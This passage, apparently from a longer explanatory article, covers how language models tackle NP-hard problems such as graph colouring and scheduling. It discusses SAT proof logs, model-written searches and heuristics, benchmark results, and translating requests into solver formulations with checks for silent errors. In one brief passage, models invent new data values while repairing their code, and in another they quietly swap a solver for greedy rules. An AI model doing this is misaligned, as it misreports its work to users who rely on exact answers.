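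Checking is quick relative to the length of the log, because the log contains every step and the checker doesn't have to search for them. But the log can be enormous.

For example, *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph* (Heule and Przybocki, 2026) presents a graph that needs five colours and can be drawn in the plane with every edge one unit long. A picture of a five-colouring proves that five are enough, and anyone can check it against the graph's 2,198 edges. The solver CaDiCaL took about 2.3 hours and 73 million conflicts to prove that four are too few. The researchers had split the problem into six cases, so the log also had to include a proof that the cases covered every possibility.

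The number of vertices in a graph is a poor guide to the length of a proof that four colours are not enough. The previous record graph has 509 vertices, yet CaDiCaL rules out four colours for it in about three seconds, with a thousandth as many conflicts.

Other logs have been far longer. For Keller's conjecture, a question about tiling space with cubes, *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019) reports logs of 224 gigabytes with 6.18 billion steps. The checker needed only about a tenth of the steps. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one colour. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reconstructed the proof that this is impossible. The logs took up 175 terabytes, and 389 terabytes after conversion to a more detailed format. Solving took 508 days of processor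 time, and the final check took 2,608 days. The solver in *Happy Ending* (2024) avoided storing such files by sending its log straight to a formally verified checker, which validated it during the search.

A language model could not write out logs this long. Some problems have short proofs, such as the ring argument, but finding one takes insight into the particular graph.

A valid log proves only that the formula has no solution. Someone still has to check that the formula describes the right problem. Putman (2026) did this with unusual care in *A 112-Vertex Counterexample to the Petersen Coloring Conjecture*. The conjecture concerned a way of labelling the edges of certain graphs, and Putman found a graph with no such labelling. Putman encoded the problem in two independent ways, obtained a checked log for each, and ran the same encoders on a graph that does have a labelling to make sure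 that they could also produce a formula with a solution.

### Why machine-checked theorems are compatible with unreliable answers

Putman used OpenAI's language models extensively in the discovery and the search, but the result does not depend on their reliability, because the solver and the log checker would have exposed a graph that did have a labelling. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a similar safeguard, a computer-checked version released with it. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a system can produce many faulty attempts and still end with a correct proof. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts almost guarantee a success. A person who asks a chatbot for a timetable in text usually gets one attempt, without such a check.

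The two kinds of success are also counted differently. One valid proof settles a theorem, however many attempts failed before it, and a list of proved theorems omits the problems on which the system failed. A solver for exam timetables has to be right about each new instance it receives.

Proving a general statement can also be different from solving an instance of it. Heule and Przybocki note that OpenAI proved in September 2026 that colouring the plane takes at least six colours if points one unit apart must have different colours. By an older theorem, some finite graph with edges of unit length therefore also needs at least six. The proof does not construct such a graph, and Heule and Przybocki knew of none as of late November 2026.

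## Having the model write the program

An outside checker can reject a wrong colouring, but the model still has to find a correct one. When the model writes a program instead, a computer runs the search and executes each step exactly, even over millions of steps. The program can also read the graph from a file, which helped GraphGym's programs stay accurate on much larger graphs.

The remaining risks are an inexact algorithm, a coding mistake, and running out of time or memory.

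### Library routines, exact searches and heuristics

The shortest program calls a library routine. This avoids most coding errors, but the answer is guaranteed to be exact only if the routine is exact. For example, the colouring function in networkx, a popular Python library for graphs, is greedy, so it may use more colours than necessary.

The model can also write an exact search itself. The function below tries to colour vertices 0 to n − 1 with k colours, where `adj[v]` lists the neighbours of v.

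```python
def colour(v):
    if v == n:
        return True
    for c in range(k):
        if all(col[u] != c for u in adj[v] if u < v):
            col[v] = c
            if colour(v + 1):
                return True
    return False
```

This is the backtracking method from the first section. If the rest of the graph cannot be coloured once vertex v has colour c, the loop tries the next colour for v. If the model replaces the inner `if colour(v + 1)` statement with `return colour(v + 1)`, the function becomes greedy, because it keeps the first legal colour for each vertex and never tries another.

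The faulty version still colours the six-vertex graph correctly with its usual numbering. If we renumber the vertices in the order 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 0, the greedy rule needs a fourth colour, so the function returns `False` for k = 3 even though a 3-colouring exists. Every colouring it does find is valid, so checking the colourings would never expose the bug.

For large instances, a model may deliberately choose a heuristic. Simulated annealing, for example, starts from a complete solution and makes small random changes. It keeps every improvement and, early on, some changes for the worse, which help it escape solutions that no single small change can improve. Such a program can find very good tours of thousands of cities, but it does not calculate how much longer they are than the shortest tour.

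### Problems that differ in one detail

The right algorithm depends on details of the problem. P2NPCBench, which Sayeedi and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether a model can choose it. Each of the benchmark's 12 problem families pairs an NP-complete problem with a similar one that has a polynomial-time algorithm. A method that works for one may be wrong or needlessly slow for the other.

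To remove textbook cues, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem as an unfamiliar practical scenario, without naming the problem or an algorithm. Four other models tried to solve each version, and Gemini used their reasoning to write a harder one. This continued until all four models failed, or for at most ten rounds. Automatic checks tested whether the original reference program still gave the right answers. The benchmark has 2,114 problem statements from all rounds, averaging 378 words each.

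Each of the 12 models then wrote one Python program per statement, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table gives the percentage of correct programs for the NP-complete problem and its polynomial twin, first averaged over all 12 models and then for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

| Family | NP-complete problem | Polynomial twin | All models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
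|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Three colours | Two colours | 40 / 75 | 52 / 100 |
| Satisfiability | Three literals per clause | Two literals per clause | 46 / 71 | 77 / 97 |
| Matching | Groups of three | Pairs | 64 / 70 | 78 / 92 |
| Clique or independent set | Any graph | Overlapping intervals on a line | 51 / 84 | 75 / 99 |
| Cheapest connecting tree | Some vertices must be connected | All vertices must be connected | 33 / 68 | 77 / 95 |
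| Job scheduling | Each job has its own order of machines | Two machines, same order for all jobs | 29 / 74 | 87 / 100 |
| Exact cover | Sets of three | Sets of two | 21 / 62 | 46 / 95 |
| Arranging vertices in a line | Any graph | Trees | 20 / 46 | 68 / 82 |
| Network flow in whole units | Several goods | One good | 34 / 54 | 54 / 96 |
| Edge colouring | Three edges at every vertex | Bipartite graphs | 24 / 27 | 83 / 86 |
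| Cheapest cut | Three or more points to separate | Two points to separate | 26 / 57 | 50 / 94 |
| Scheduling with prerequisites | Several machines | One machine | 37 / 79 | 73 / 97 |

The models averaged 35.4% on the NP-complete problems and 63.8% on their twins. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, scored 68.4% and 94.4%. All 12 models averaged lower on the NP-complete problems, but the gap varies widely between problem families. It almost disappears for edge colouring, partly because the polynomial algorithm is itself hard to write, and most models failed on both versions.

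### Why the programs failed

Sayeedi and colleagues classified the failed tests by what the program did.

| Outcome | NP-complete problems | Polynomial twins |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 33.2% | 46.6% |
| Ran out of time | 22.7% | 30.2% |

The original grader did not distinguish crashes from wrong answers on the NP-complete problems, so the researchers estimated the split by re-running a sample of 300 failures. Of the crashes, 46.5% were syntax or indentation errors, typically because the response stopped in the middle of the program or mixed prose with the code. These errors make up about a fifth of all failures on the NP-complete problems, but they are little evidence of how well a model can design a search. A single test run would have exposed them. Another 27.1% of the crashes came from misreading the input format.

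Some wrong answers came from inexact methods. In one scheduling test, two jobs each needed ten minutes on each of two machines, in opposite orders. Both jobs can run at once and then swap machines, which takes 20 minutes. A program by Mistral Medium 3.5 scheduled the jobs one after the other and answered 40. Its schedule broke no rule, so only a comparison with the known optimum revealed the error. On another scheduling test, the same model's program answered 5 when the optimum was 10. It calculated the total work on the busiest machine, which is a lower bound, and did not account for the rule that the steps of a job must follow one another.

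Other programs were correct but needed too much memory or time. For a problem that involves arranging vertices in a line, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote an exact method that stores a value for every subset of the vertices. With 50 vertices, each table needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ entries, so the program ran out of memory. For an exact-cover problem, the same model wrote a backtracking search that always branched on the lowest-numbered uncovered item, and it ran out of time. Branching on the item with the fewest remaining options would have kept the search much smaller.

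### The effects of more time and new wording

Programs for the NP-complete problems were run with time limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds per test, which the models were told in advance. Raising the limit from 1 second to 10 increased the average score only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and no model gained more than 5.1 points. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that most failures came from incorrect or broken programs rather than slow ones. The paper does not explain why the average score at 10 seconds is below the overall average of 35.4%.

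The classification of failures supports that conclusion better than the time experiment does. If a program checks 2ⁿ possibilities, ten times as much time lets it handle only about three more items, so a program that would need an hour fails at every time limit. The memory failure above also counts as a crash, although exponential growth caused it. Some of the three-colouring tests have up to about 1,200 vertices and a hidden solution that the researchers call infeasible to find by search. NP-hardness therefore explains some of the gap, though not syntax errors.

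Rewording had a larger effect. Average accuracy fell from 61.4% on the original statements to 41.9% on the final versions for the NP-complete problems, and from 86.0% to 56.4% for their polynomial twins. Models solved 99.0% of the original clique and independent-set problems on intervals, but 46.7% of the final versions. The gap between the two classes narrowed from 24.6 to 14.5 points, which the researchers take as a sign that familiarity with textbook wording caused part of it. But the polynomial problems went through more rounds of rewriting (6.6 on average, against 5.0), which could explain some of their larger drop.

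These scores probably understate how well the same models write programs in ordinary use. The rewriting process was designed to make models fail. Each model had only one attempt, could not test or debug its program, and could not use common libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and networkx. Some statements may also be faulty. Three annotators checked 480 statements and rejected 20, which the researchers removed. If the unchecked statements have the same error rate, about 70 faulty ones remain in the benchmark.

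### The same model with a clear specification and a sandbox

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better under more favourable conditions. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested it in August on three areas of operations research, the study of mathematical methods for planning and logistics. In the inventory problems, the model had to design a rule for how much stock to order in each period. In the queueing problems, it had to design a rule for which queue each server should work on. The assortment problems, the most clearly combinatorial of the three, involve choosing which products to offer to maximise expected revenue.

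In the more demanding version of the test, the model received a description of a class of problems, without a particular instance, and had to return one program that would work for every instance in the class. In all ten classes, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs on average beat the best method from earlier papers or came within 0.1% of it. In seven classes, they did so on every instance. For six queueing networks too large to solve exactly, the programs' costs were on average 5% lower than those of neural-network policies that earlier researchers had trained separately for each network.

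The conditions differed from P2NPCBench in almost every respect.

| | P2NPCBench | Baek |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Disguised as a practical scenario | Full mathematical description |
| Requirement | Correct answer on every test | Best value the program can find |
| Running code while designing | No | Yes, with up to an hour of computation for inventory and queueing |
| Libraries | Standard Python | Standard Python, NumPy and SciPy |
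| If the program is defective | Counts as a failure | The model may get another run |
| Time to solve an instance | 1 to 10 seconds | About 30 seconds |

Test runs explain only part of the contrast with P2NPCBench. When Baek repeated some of the tests without letting the model run any code, the inventory programs stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the originals, and average revenue in the assortment problems did not change. Queueing results worsened more, with the cost on a small two-queue network rising from almost exactly optimal to 9.7% above the optimum. The clear specifications and a scoring system that accepts near-optimal answers probably explain much of the rest.

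How the prompt defined the problem also affected which algorithm the model chose. When a prompt described one type of small queueing network, GPT-5.6 Sol used dynamic programming, an exact method that works out the best decision in each situation from the best decisions in later ones. When a single prompt covered all types of network, the model wrote a general-purpose rule instead. That rule cost up to 83% more than the optimum on one type of small network and 98% more on another.

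Models quickly got better at writing these programs. On six inventory instances small enough to solve exactly, the solutions from GPT-5.1's program (November 2025) cost 30% to 79% more than the optimum. Those from GPT-5.4's program (March 2026) cost 2% to 3% more, and those from GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at most 0.14% more. The results seem repeatable. In ten further runs for each of the ten classes, most working programs performed similarly, and only three of the 100 programs remained defective.

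GPT-5.6 Sol's program found the best assortment in all 628 instances of one assortment problem, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the instances are simple. Each has only two kinds of product, and products of the same kind differ only in price. An exact program can therefore sort the products of each kind by price and try every combination of how many to take from each list. GPT-5.6 Sol's program does not use this shortcut. It combines greedy construction, random starts and local improvements, and does not solve the general problem exactly.

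The model's designs were mostly adaptations of existing ideas. For the large queueing networks, Baek found that a published family of rules did as well as the model's designs after careful tuning. For one inventory problem, the model added an adjustment for uncertainty to a known policy, which lowered costs by about 0.4%. The existing literature may have made these problems easier, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model would do on problems that lack good published methods.

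### Model-written heuristics against specialised solvers

The survey *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) reports that algorithms designed with language models sometimes outperform expert-designed ones on classical problems. Three benchmarks from 2025 help show when this happens. They predate GPT-5.6 Sol, so they are more useful for comparing methods and problems than for judging current models.

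*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares programs written by language models with programs the researchers wrote themselves, spending up to 30 minutes per problem and using any tools they liked, including AI. Its 36 problems cover areas such as packing, scheduling and routing, and each program has ten seconds per instance. The score for an instance is the ratio between the program's result and the best known one, arranged so that 1 is a match and 0 is a failure.

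| Method | Average score | Problems with a valid answer to every instance | Instances within about 1% of the best known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, one attempt | 0.57 | 36% | 19% |
| o3-mini, repeated refinement | 0.84 | 56% | 45% |
| Researchers, 30 minutes | 0.80 | 61% | 39% |
| Gurobi | 0.32 | 25% | 19% |

In the refinement method, o3-mini saw how its best program scored on practice instances and then revised it, for up to 64 steps. On the travelling-salesman problem, it first made its code faster, then added random changes to escape from poor tours, and finally added simulated annealing. The refined programs beat the researchers' programs on 25 of the 36 problems. However, on 16 problems they broke a rule, crashed or ran out of time on at least one instance.

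Gurobi is a leading commercial solver for integer programming, and its low score mainly reflects the test conditions. Sun and colleagues chose the ten-second limit so that most instances could not be solved exactly. They also used a language model to draft the formulations for Gurobi and then corrected them by hand, and a poor formulation can slow a solver considerably.

Specialised solvers did much better than model-written programs on much larger problems with an hour per instance. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used instances of eight problems from competitions and public collections, including travelling-salesman problems with up to ten million cities. On the easier instances, the best specialised solvers often came within 1% of the optimum. Programs from three systems that use language models to write and revise code had average gaps of 7% to 10% on the easier instances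 and 19% to 31% on the harder ones. An infeasible answer counted as a gap of 100%, so these averages combine poor solutions with failures.

One exception was a model-written program that beat KaMIS, a specialised program for finding large independent sets, on the easier instances. The model-written program simplified the graph, solved small remaining pieces exactly and used a heuristic on larger ones. Another beat HGS, a leading program for routing several vehicles, on the harder instances. But the same systems did far worse on the travelling-salesman problem, which is also a routing problem. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models have learned many algorithms but cannot reliably identify which will work well.

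*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) compares models with many more people, using 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which about a thousand participants compete to write the best heuristic. Some contests last about four hours and others one or two weeks. On the contest's performance scale, the human average is 1,260, and 8.5% of human results reach 2,000. In a one-shot setting, without long refinement, OpenAI's o3 averaged 1,044, the highest score among the leading models, and none of them reached 2,000 on any problem. One-shot scores probably understate what these models could achieve with more attempts, since o3-mini improved so much through refinement in CO-Bench.

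### A strong heuristic is not an exact solver

None of these successes produced an exact solver. KaMIS and HGS are heuristics, so a program can beat them and still miss the optimum. Nobody knows the optimum for many of FrontierCO's harder instances, where a gap of zero means only that the program matched the best known solution. Imajuku and colleagues chose contest problems whose optima are infeasible to compute, so ALE-Bench can rank programs but cannot show that any answer is optimal.

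Simulated annealing stops when it reaches its time limit, so a three-colouring may exist even if it finds none. The nine-line backtracking function above returns `False` only after ruling out every possibility.

A tour within 1% of the best may be good enough for planning delivery routes, but a school that wants to know whether its exams could fit into one fewer time slot needs an exact answer. Even a perfect record on past instances does not settle such a question. We know that GPT-5.6 Sol's assortment program found the optimum in all 628 cases only because Baek wrote a separate program that used the hidden structure to calculate the exact answers.

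## Translating the problem for a classical solver

Delegating the problem to a classical solver avoids the risks of a search written by the model, because many people have already tested the solver. Most of the remaining errors come from translating the request.

Delegating the work to a solver is one of several ways to use a language model on these problems. *Advances in LLM-Assisted Combinatorial Optimization* (Tian, Wang et al., 2026) divides the field into mathematical programming, where a solver works on a formal statement of the problem; heuristics; and end-to-end methods, where the model produces the answer itself. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Soprano et al., 2026), a review of 103 studies, describes the usual way to prepare a problem for a solver. Someone identifies the decisions, rules and goals in a request and turns them into variables, constraints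 and an objective. The result is a *formulation*, and one request can have many correct ones.

### From a request to an answer and back

Suppose a school asks whether six exams fit into three time slots, and lists the nine pairs of exams that have a student in common. This is the six-vertex colouring problem. The decisions are which slot to give each exam. The rules require the two exams in each listed pair to be in different slots. The school has asked a yes/no question, so the formulation needs no objective.

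For a SAT solver, the language model writes out the 18 variables and 33 clauses described earlier. Variable number 3v + c can stand for "vertex v has colour c", with red as colour 1, green as 2 and blue as 3. SAT solvers read the clauses from a text file in which a minus sign means "not" and a zero ends each clause.

| Line in the file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `13 14 15 0` | Vertex 4 is red, green or blue |
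| `-1 -4 0` | Vertices 0 and 1 are not both red |
| `-12 -18 0` | Vertices 3 and 5 are not both blue |

The solver might return an assignment in which variables 1, 6, 8, 12, 14 and 17 are true and the rest are false. Translated back, this assignment makes vertex 0 red, vertices 2, 4 and 5 green, and vertices 1 and 3 blue.

The clauses allow a vertex to have two colours at once. This is harmless because neither colour can be shared with a neighbour, so the translation back can use either. A correct formulation can therefore look incomplete, which makes formulations hard to judge by eye.

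If the school wants as few slots as possible, the formulation also needs an objective. An integer program with four available colours can use a variable x(v,c) that is 1 if vertex v has colour c, and a variable y(c) that is 1 if any vertex has colour c:

minimise y(1) + y(2) + y(3) + y(4)

subject to x(v,1) + x(v,2) + x(v,3) + x(v,4) = 1 for every vertex v,

and x(u,c) + x(v,c) ≤ y(c) for every edge u-v and every colour c.

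The solver returns an optimum of 3.

Now suppose that the language model misreads the school's list and adds an edge 4-5 that is not in it. The extra edge adds three clauses to the SAT file, and the solver reports that the resulting 36 clauses have no solution. This is correct for the ten-edge graph, and a proof log would pass its check. The language model then wrongly reports that three slots are too few, and the school books a fourth slot it does not need.

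### How accurately models translate

In the simplest form of delegation, the model only has to extract the data. Wang and Roth tested this in *LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers*, using GPT-4o and o1 on four NP-hard problems, including knapsack and finding a round trip through every vertex of a graph. They used everyday descriptions that contained distractors, such as the number of packages a delivery hub handles each day. They compared reasoning in text, a tree search in which the model suggested changes to a solution, and translation into structured data for a conventional algorithm. Translation was the most reliable and gave the best balance between accuracy and token use. It worked best when the model listed each vertex's neighbours in the order in which the description mentioned them.

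The researchers supplied an algorithm for each problem in this test, so the models did not have to write constraints. The study is also a short, preliminary one of models from 2024, so it is better evidence for how the methods rank than for current error rates.

CP-Bench tests the harder task of writing the constraints. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) expanded it from 101 problems to 164, with a median of 12 constraints per problem. The model receives a description of each problem and writes a formulation in MiniZinc, a specialised language, or in Python with the CPMpy or OR-Tools library. A program runs the formulation and checks whether the solution satisfies a reference formulation and, for optimisation problems, matches its optimum.

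Among seven models from 2025, the best single-attempt scores were 75.0% in Python and 57.3% in MiniZinc. The researchers suggest that models do better in Python because their training included so much of it. They also tried a method that uses more computation, in which the model writes ten formulations, the solver runs them all, and a program selects one that gives the most common solution. The model then reviews and revises that formulation up to ten times. The table shows GPT-5.1's accuracy in percent.

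| Modelling system | One attempt | Ten formulations, then review |
|---|---|---|
| MiniZinc | 37.8 | 73.2 |
| OR-Tools | 68.9 | 88.4 |
| CPMpy | 70.1 | 90.2 |

*CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a live Python session in which it could run and revise its formulation. The model solved all 101 of the original problems in each of three runs. In one puzzle, it had to replace letters with digits so that a 20-digit addition was correct. It first made each 20-digit number a single variable, which was too large for the solver. After seeing the error message, it rewrote the addition column by column with carried digits.

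Before the test, Szeider had clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 reference formulations. One travelling-salesman problem, for example, did not specify whether to round or truncate distances, which can change the best tour. The perfect score therefore depends partly on clear statements. But Michailidis and colleagues had also corrected their problems, and single attempts still failed on at least a quarter of them, so running and revising the code probably accounts for much of the gain.

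Research on linear and integer programs uses other benchmarks. *COMPASS* (Nguyen, Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves templates for common types of formulation and learns from solver runs which templates work. The figures below show GPT-5-mini's accuracy, in percent, with and without the system.

| Benchmark | Problems | Plain prompt | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 245 | 89.7 | 95.9 |
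| MAMO, easy | 652 | 82.2 | 88.2 |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| LPWP | 288 | 64.6 | 72.2 |
| MAMO, complex | 211 | 49.7 | 57.8 |
| OptMATH | 166 | 36.7 | 48.0 |

NL4Opt's problems average two variables and three constraints, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can correctly translate a real timetabling problem. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher on the harder benchmarks.

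Errors in the reference answers also make the scores uncertain. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that between 15% and 54% of the annotations in such benchmarks contain errors, with IndustryOR the worst. The survey calls published scores optimistic for this reason, but a wrong reference answer can also cause a correct formulation to be marked wrong. If 54% of IndustryOR's answers were still wrong, a score of 78% would be hard to explain, so COMPASS presumably used a corrected version.

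Accuracy can fall sharply on larger problems. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models that scored well on small benchmarks scored only 0% to 5.5% at industrial scale.

### Formulations that run but state the wrong problem

A formulation can fail visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, or it can run without errors and return the best answer to a different problem, which researchers call a silent failure.

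As translation improves, silent failures, meaning wrong formulations that produce no visible error, make up a larger share of the remaining failures. In GPT-5.1's best run on the 164 problems, two failures were crashes or badly formatted answers, and 13 were wrong formulations. Fixing a crash can also expose a wrong formulation. After one round of review, Kimi K2's visible errors fell from 37 to 16, while its wrong formulations rose from 17 to 31.

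*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can repair each type of error on IndustryOR. Three rounds of self-review fixed 66.7% of the visible errors (which here include formulations the solver finds infeasible) but only 21.4% of the silent ones. Silent errors are harder to repair because the solver returns a plausible optimal value, with no error message to help the model find the mistake. The paper's system trains a separate model to distinguish correct code from code that runs but is wrong, and uses that model's scores to guide a search for a better formulation. This raised GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy on IndustryOR from 47.6% to 64.3%.

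*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between how often a model's code runs and how often its answers are right. It introduces 190 retail planning problems in which storage limits, shelf lives, delivery times and other rules interact. DeepSeek-V3.2's code returned a solution for 173 of them, but only one had the right optimal value. Claude Opus 4.6's code returned a solution for 137, of which 43 were right. With a more structured prompt and several rounds of checks and repairs, all 190 of Claude's programs ran, but only 59 were right.

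Some of these failures may be differences of interpretation. For example, the reference formulation includes no storage cost for stock in its last period of shelf life, and Lian and colleagues treat the common alternative as an error. They describe most of Claude's remaining failures as internally consistent but different ways of breaking down the problem. The resulting plans could still be wrong for a retailer.

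Missing or incorrect constraints are the most common formulation error, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. In *FrontierOR*, they were Claude Opus 4.6's largest error category, at 39.1%, while the newer Claude Fable 5's largest was programming mistakes, at 32.0%. *OptArgus* (2026) lists many subtler errors, such as turning a preference into a strict rule, or maximising a cost instead of minimising it, which would make a power company's solver choose the most expensive generators first.

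Sometimes the model stops using the solver. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes a test in which leading models wrote formal formulations for travelling-salesman problems with five cities but switched to greedy rules for eight. A user who expects a proven optimum would then get a heuristic answer.

### Safeguards and what they catch

One safeguard is to have the program read its data from a file, so that the language model never copies the graph. This made a large difference for GraphGym's bigger graphs but almost none for the small problems in DCP-Bench-Open, where GPT-5.1 scored about 91% with the data in the prompt and 90.2% with it outside. A file also protects the data during repairs. Lian and colleagues saw models make up new data values while fixing their code, so they blocked any repair that replaced the data. According to *OptSkills* (2026), the LEAN-LLM-OPT system can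 retrieve data from CSV files for large problems.

A second program can check the solver's answer against the original request. How much this reveals depends on the mistake.

| Mistake in the formulation | Possible result | Does checking the answer against the rules reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | A plan that breaks the rule | Yes, if the plan breaks it |
| Extra rule | A plan that costs too much, or a false impossibility answer | No |
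| Wrong objective | A valid plan that is best for another goal | No |

In formulating the travelling-salesman problem, for example, it is easy to require one road into each city and one road out but forget to forbid separate loops. The solver may then return two loops of ten cities each, which any check of the route will reject. If it happens to return a single tour, that tour is still the shortest, because every valid tour also satisfies the incomplete set of rules and the solver found nothing shorter. The same formulation may still fail on the next set of cities.

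If the solver reports that no solution exists, the user has no answer to check but can ask for a minimal set of conflicting constraints. For the ten-edge graph, this set involves all ten edges, because removing any one would make three colours enough. Comparing these edges with the school's nine pairs shows which one was invented. Even in a timetable with hundreds of exams, the conflict may involve only a few pairs, which a person can check by hand.

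Tests with known answers can catch extra rules as well as missing ones. For the school's problem, the nine-edge graph should give "yes" and the ten-edge graph "no". The tests need to cover different data, because models often build details of the example, such as the length of a list, into the formulation. Michailidis and colleagues had several sets of data for 23 of their problems, and showed the model only one set for each. GPT-5.1's formulations solved 18 of these problems with the set it had seen, but only 14 with every set.

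A school can also test the formulation with last year's exams and timetable. If the solver rejects a timetable that worked, the formulation contains a rule that is too strict. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes VRPCoder, a vehicle-routing system that tests formulations this way, using one valid plan and others that each break a single rule.

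Li and Hai's method tests a formulation without needing to know the correct answer. It changes a number in the problem and checks whether the optimum moves in an impossible direction. For example, raising a budget can never make the best plan worse, so if the minimum cost rises from 3,540 to 3,890 when the budget grows, the formulation must be wrong. They derived a set of these tests from the theory of linear programming, and the whole set takes about 25 quick solver runs per formulation.

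The tests caught 56.1% of the main types of error and raised no false alarms on correct formulations. A simpler test from *ReLoop* shrinks a limit drastically and raises an alarm if the optimum changes by less than 5%. Li and Hai's version of this simpler test flagged 54.9% of the same correct formulations, because some limits have little effect on the optimum. The first tests' guarantee against false alarms depends on each number's role, such as "budget" or "unit cost", being right. When a language model extracted these roles, only 23.2% of the alarms on formulations with the right optimum came from real defects. A further check then removed most of the false alarms. A formulation can also pass the tests and still be wrong, for example if the error is in a constraint that never affects any of the test runs.

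Another safeguard is to compare two formulations of the same request. Their optimal values alone can't show that they are equivalent, because different problems can have the same optimum. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to look for a decision that one formulation allows and the other forbids. If the solver proves that no such decision exists in either direction, and a similar search finds no difference between the objectives, the formulations are equivalent. For a nine-edge and a ten-edge version of the school's problem, the solver would find a colouring in which vertices 4 and 5 have the same colour, which points to the edge 4-5.

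ORSMT compares a language model's mathematical formulation of a problem with its solver code and repairs mismatches. Across 3,034 problems and six model sizes, this raised the share of matching pairs from 43.2% to 88.2%, and the share that both matched and gave the right answer from 25.2% to 40.2%. After repair, 48% of all pairs matched but gave the wrong answer.

Agreement between formulations is much stronger evidence when they are independent, because two attempts by the same language model may misread the request in the same way. Putman's two encodings of the Petersen colouring problem are a careful example of independent formulations. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) reports that independent reconstruction and expert review were used to check the descriptions in MIPLIB-NL, a collection of 223 industrial problems stated in words with separate data, for faithfulness.

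Other systems use a language model for part of the check. *SAC-Opt* reconstructs the meaning of each part of the code, compares it with the request and corrects only the parts that differ. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.7% across seven datasets. *VeriSimpl* uses the solver to generate simplified cases that test whether the formulation matches the intent of the request.

### What solvers can finish, and what a time-out means

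Given a correct formulation, classical solvers can handle far larger problems than language models can solve in text. In 2006 Concorde, a program for the travelling-salesman problem, proved that a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. The proof took about 136 years of processor time across many machines. The language models tested in NLCO rarely found the best tour through 16 to 25 cities.

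Solvers can still fail on much smaller problems. As of 2024, nobody knew whether the links between 43 points can be coloured red and blue so that no five points have all the links among them in one colour. As a SAT problem, this has only 903 variables, one for each link.

The choice of formulation and solver also affects solving time. On pigeonhole formulas, a standard clause-learning solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. An integer-programming solver can refute them immediately by adding up the constraints if the formulation expresses "at most one pigeon in this hole" as a single sum.

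*Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026) gives no optimality rate for routing several vehicles between 50 places, because it describes finding the optimum as intractable at that size. This limit applies to general-purpose methods, since specialised exact programs have solved instances with well over 100 customers. A language model that uses a general solver may therefore fail to find an optimum that a specialised program could find.

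When a solver stops, its status determines what the language model can truthfully tell the user.

| Solver's report | What the user knows about the formulation |
|---|---|
| Optimal | This is the best solution |
| Feasible, with a bound | This solution works, and no solution can beat the bound |
| Infeasible | No solution exists |
| Unknown | The solver found no solution and did not rule one out |

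Suppose an integer-programming solver reaches its time limit with a timetable of 14 slots and a lower bound of 12.3. The number of slots must be whole, so every timetable needs at least 13, but the school doesn't know whether 13 are enough. With more time, the solver might settle the question by finding a timetable with 13 slots or by raising the bound above 13.

A careless translation can lose these distinctions. The sample code in DCP-Bench-Open's basic prompt prints "No solution found" whenever the solver returns no solution. With a time limit, that message could mean either "infeasible" or "unknown", and a language model might report both as impossible. Even an "optimal" result may not be exact, because the commercial solver Gurobi stops by default once its solution is provably within 0.01% of the best. A user who needs the exact optimum has to tighten that setting.

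A time-out can also be a sign of a bad formulation. In Szeider's tests with other language models, some solver runs reached a 20-minute limit, and judging from the logs, those models did not appear to be getting any closer to a correct formulation.

### When delegation is worth it

Delegation is most useful when the rules are clear and the user needs a proven optimum or a proof that no solution exists. Without a solver, success rates are much lower. *ConstraintBench* (2026) tested six leading models on solving 200 operations research tasks directly, and none gave a feasible and optimal answer more than 30.5% of the time. Translation can also take little compute. CP-Agent used an average of 3,000 output tokens and 52 seconds per problem, while the reasoning models in NLCO often wrote more than 16,000 tokens on a large instance. The problems differ, so the comparison is rough.

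The effort of checking a formulation carefully is spread over many uses in a repeated task, such as making a timetable every term, but may not be worthwhile for a single small problem. If a feasible answer is enough, the model can propose a colouring in text and a short program can check it.

Delegating to a classical solver also helps less when an instance is too large for exact search and the user only wants a good solution. A heuristic may then find a better plan than an exact solver in the same time. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* also describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer seven types of NP-hard problem directly. Its answers were 1% to 8% from the optimum, which may be close enough for a delivery route but would not show whether 13 exam slots are enough.

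Some requests are too vague to formalise as written. If a school asks for a timetable that is "fair to students", the language model has to supply a definition of fairness. It could limit each student to one exam a day, minimise the number of students with two on the same day, or give extra weight to difficult subjects. Each definition has its own optimum, and a proof that a timetable is optimal under one of them does not show that the school wanted that definition.

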